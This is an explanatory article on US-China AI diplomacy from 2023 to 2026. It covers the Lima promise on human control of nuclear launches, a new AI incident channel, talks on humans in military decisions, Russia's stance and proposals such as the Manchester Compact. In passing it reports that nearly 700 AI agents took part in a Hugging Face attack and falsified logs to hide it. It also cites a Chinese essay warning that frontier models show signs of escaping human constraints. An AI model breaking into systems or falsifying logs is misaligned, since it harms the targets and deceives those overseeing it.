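The United States could order the removal of Huawei's equipment without China's consent, but a joint pause in frontier training would require it. The two governments have so far promised to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches, to talk about AI, and to warn each other of serious accidents, but neither has promised to slow AI development.

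| Date | What the governments agreed | Where the promise appears | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States and China: humans decide whether to use nuclear weapons | Each government's written account of a meeting | Almost nothing |
| September 2026 | United States and China: regular talks on AI | Both governments' written accounts | Whether the talks take place |
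| September 2026 | United States and China: a channel for AI incidents | Both governments' written accounts, without rules for its use | Whether it exists, but not what a country leaves out |
| November 2026 | United States and China: humans take part in major military decisions | A television interview with the US Treasury secretary | Almost nothing |
| November 2026 | United States, China and Russia: talks on nuclear risks | A written declaration, with no date for the talks | Whether the talks take place |

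### From Geneva to Lima

Presidents Biden and Xi discussed the dangers of AI in California in November 2023, and Xi seemed serious about wanting an emergency channel, according to the Los Angeles Times. At follow-up talks in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to export controls, four attendees told the newspaper. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Beijing naturally suspects a trap whenever Washington proposes limits on a technology.

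Six months later, Biden and Xi met in Lima and did agree on a limit. According to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*, the White House said they had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and the official Chinese summary made the same point. This is still the clearest limit on AI that both governments have put in writing.

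The agreement to keep humans in control of the decision to launch nuclear weapons required little of either leader, since neither had much reason to want a machine making that decision. Nobody can verify compliance, and a president misled by a false AI warning could order a launch without breaking the agreement.

Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks, but they didn't seem very interested. That changed in spring 2026, when the ability of Anthropic's Mythos to break into computer systems alarmed Washington and Beijing. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, American officials were quietly exploring an emergency channel again.

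### A channel for accidents

On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said they had not discussed American export controls, according to UDN's *川習會倒數4天！美中同意建立AI對話機制 美財長曝談判「非常成功」*.

China's commerce ministry later confirmed that the two sides had held the first session of an AI dialogue during that round of talks, as Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reported. Bessent and He also lead their countries' trade negotiations, and the dialogue is part of the same arrangement. This gives it regular meetings and senior attention, but a trade dispute could also end it. The current trade truce runs for only two months past 10 November, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

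Trump and Xi endorsed the plan at the White House that week. The American fact sheet calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue because Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the fact sheet says the two countries will exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for incidents. China's foreign ministry published the same two commitments and said it respected the American wording. The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. But CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that Trump told reporters the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

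The published terms leave most of the details unsettled. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it isn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents. They would then need a common threshold and probably some technical staff.

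Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent that breaks into websites or other systems. Nearly 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack and falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the two countries would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson says that word of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

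The channel would be most useful after an accident had crossed a border. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, China would see the attack and want to know whether Washington had ordered it. A prompt explanation might prevent retaliation if China believed it. The channel would be much less useful for accidents inside a laboratory, because a government that reported one would reveal how capable an unreleased model was. If it said nothing, its rival couldn't tell whether there had been an accident.

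A channel can also fail when the two countries most need it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Triolo thinks an AI channel could remain useful in tense periods if both sides protect the sensitive information they share through it.

The channel resembles the secure lines that Scher and colleagues propose as an early step towards a treaty. Neither government has announced the accompanying measures, such as advance notice of large training runs.

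### Humans in military decisions

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then described the agreement more narrowly, saying "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

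The first rule would apply each time a drone chose a target. The second would let a general approve an operation and leave the drones to choose every target in it. It would hardly affect the autonomous weapons that the Pentagon wants to buy. "Involved" is also vague, since it could describe someone who selects each target or someone who watches the machine do it.

VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks contains the agreement, so nobody can settle the question by reading it. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), the Chinese account of the meeting has Xi saying that AI must always remain under human control, but it doesn't mention a military limit. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither government has explained how the understanding would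 work.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, supports the idea but thinks it needs clear limits. He told VOA that the Chinese armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions, and that without a list of decisions reserved for people, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. He also thinks nobody has yet worked out in enough detail how an AI error could start or prolong a war.

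The understanding shows that Trump is willing to discuss limits on military use of AI. He also said that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But at the same summit he opposed any "globalist" regulation and called AI "almost completely good". Bessent said the military understanding would not affect competition over AI, and that American companies needed to keep their lead.

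### The round planned for late November

Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the next round of the dialogue to cover how each country tests advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Comparing tests would be a modest step, but an agreement to restrict models based on their capabilities would need a shared way to measure those capabilities.

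The two sides set the meeting for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri proposed in a Caixin opinion article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), that they next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Only the September session is confirmed, as it isn't clear whether the November meeting took place or produced anything.

### Why Beijing calls pacing containment

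China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's September essay as fearmongering, and the commerce ministry called it further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". Stan (2026) observes in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the commerce ministry treated one executive's essay as if it were White House policy. Trump rejected the essay's main proposal the same day.

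Xiang Ligang, a commentator on technology policy, told the state-run newspaper Global Times that Amodei accepts that slowing AI will eventually require China's cooperation, but first wants to cut off China's supply of chips and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-weight models, so it would also profit from controls on them.

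Xiang describes the plan accurately, and Amodei's reasons for wanting a larger lead over China are unlikely to persuade Beijing. In WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asks what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington also restricted China's access to computing power.

China's answer might depend on the kind of limit it was offered. If China is seven months behind and both countries halve their speed, the gap in capability stays the same, but China needs 14 months to reach today's American level, and the United States will have advanced further by then. If both countries instead accept a fixed ceiling at today's American level, China can keep advancing until it reaches the ceiling, which would take about a year on Gan's assumptions. Beijing therefore has more reason to accept a ceiling than a shared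 speed limit, but a ceiling would require Washington to give up its lead in models.

Relaxing chip controls might also bring China into an agreement, though in Gan's model it would make a pause harder to sustain. Washington has been doing the opposite. It tightened its rules on remote access to chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and both Chinese ministries that had criticised Amodei objected to the change.

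Chinese officials do see dangers in AI. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that "certain nations and organizations" could now use AI to find security flaws on a large scale and carry out complex hacking. He was mainly worried about foreigners using AI this way, which gives China a reason both to catch up and to negotiate.

In November an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, went much further. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk he had seen in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. China's delegation had dismissed a similar concern in Geneva two years earlier.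 The essay doesn't commit the government to anything, but it makes it harder to argue that Chinese leaders have never considered the danger.

Americans who have negotiated with China disagree about how to interpret its position. Sullivan thinks Chinese leaders really care more about applying AI across the economy than about building a system that can do any intellectual task. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, doubts that. He told the Los Angeles Times that leaders of China's top AI companies complain about lacking computing power, and that some have said they may never catch up with the Americans.

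If those companies are right, an agreement that held both countries at the same level would be a good deal for China. But Remler warns that Beijing could use its weakness to win concessions. The Los Angeles Times reports that after China joined the World Trade Organization and held cybersecurity talks with the Obama administration, officials in Washington came to feel that the terms had hurt American companies.

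Washington and Beijing also disagree about where to negotiate. China calls its dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" but wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Trump has told the United Nations that he opposes global control of AI.

### Russia

Russia has mostly resisted new rules on military AI. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with Russia opposed. In December 2024 Russia was one of three countries to oppose a second resolution, which 166 supported. China abstained on both autonomous weapons resolutions. Russia and North Korea also cast the only votes against a broader resolution on military AI in December 2024. Russian diplomats argue that existing laws of war are enough and that each state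 should decide for itself how to keep weapons under human control.

Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November. In their declaration, the three leaders said that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but gave no timetable. Putin acknowledged afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

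None of the declaration's four points is about AI, according to HotNews.ro's *Ce prevede „declarația de pace” în patru puncte difuzată de China*. The declaration has a passage on nuclear war, and one more sentence there could have extended the Lima promise to Russia. The omission doesn't prove that Putin refused, because nobody has said that Trump or Xi asked him.

Whether a deal between the United States and China needs Russia depends on what the deal limits. The two countries could start a pause in frontier training without Russia's agreement, because Russia has no developer near the frontier and Scher and colleagues expect outsiders to need a couple of years to catch up. The United States and China would still have to stop accelerators and researchers from moving to Russia.

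The promise about nuclear weapons that the United States and China made in Lima leaves out Russia, whose deployed arsenal is about as large as America's. In 2024 the United States had about 1,770 deployed warheads and Russia about 1,710, while China had around 500 operational warheads. The United States and China should still keep the promise, but it does nothing to prevent a Russian system from launching by mistake.

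Russia matters most for limits on drones. It is fighting a war in which jamming gives autonomous drones an advantage, and European armies are preparing to face the weapons Russia develops. The United States would find it hard to defend its NATO allies against Russia if it gave up autonomous weapons in an agreement with China and Russia kept its own.

### Rules for autonomous weapons, and the Manchester Compact

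On 21 November, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start writing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draft a text, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The governments left open whether the rules would be legally binding. The United States had proposed spending five years on a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

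These talks proceed by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block any text. This makes a weak agreement more likely, but a weak agreement that Russia accepted might affect more of the drones now in use than a strict treaty it refused to sign. A majority of countries could write a stricter treaty elsewhere, as campaigners did for landmines, but it would bind only the countries that joined. Even a strong text would not restrict the training of frontier AI models.

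On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a broader agreement, the Manchester Compact, under which countries would commit to human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. He plans to pursue it in 2027, when Britain leads the G20, which includes the United States, China and Russia.

The promise of human control should be easy to get, since Trump and Xi already say they support it. Independent checks would be a much larger concession. Washington has so far settled for a voluntary accord with its companies, and neither the American nor the Chinese account of the September summit mentions outside inspection. Burnham's proposal would not limit training either, but common rules for reporting incidents could give the channel between Washington and Beijing the thresholds it lacks.

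### How much further the governments might go

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the September results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries can support. He said the United States is ahead, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up. Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November either, though she thought a modest agreement could be a basis for later ones. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought a conversation about risks was the most realistic short-term goal. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) is a little more hopeful, since its full title includes a caution against counting them out.

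McGuire is probably right about the near future. Nothing the two governments have agreed to limits what their companies can train or requires either country to admit inspectors. A verified cap would be a much larger step than any they have taken.

But such forecasts can go out of date quickly. In May 2026 Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said there was almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI. Four months later the two governments had set up a dialogue. Mythos had frightened officials in both countries by threatening their own networks, so the danger was far less abstract than it had been at the Geneva talks.

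Another shock could lead to further cooperation, depending on its source. An accident that damaged both countries would strengthen the case for common limits. An attack with a Chinese model would more likely lead Washington to tighten its chip controls, since Bessent already describes the American lead as the best defence against such models. Liao expects deadly mistakes to keep happening until a catastrophic one forces everybody to reconsider. An agreement reached that way might come too late for a pause to help.

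American politics could also change the government's position. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. The Democrats did well in November's elections, but Ansari doesn't speak for the whole party, and Trump could veto such a bill. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University in Shanghai thinks the elections have not changed Trump's basic approach to China, so the talks, at least, may continue.

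Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could use the meeting to put their agreement about humans in military decisions in writing and specify which decisions it covers. Neither would have to open data centres to inspectors or give up any chips. If they can't agree on that text, they are unlikely to agree soon to cap AI training.
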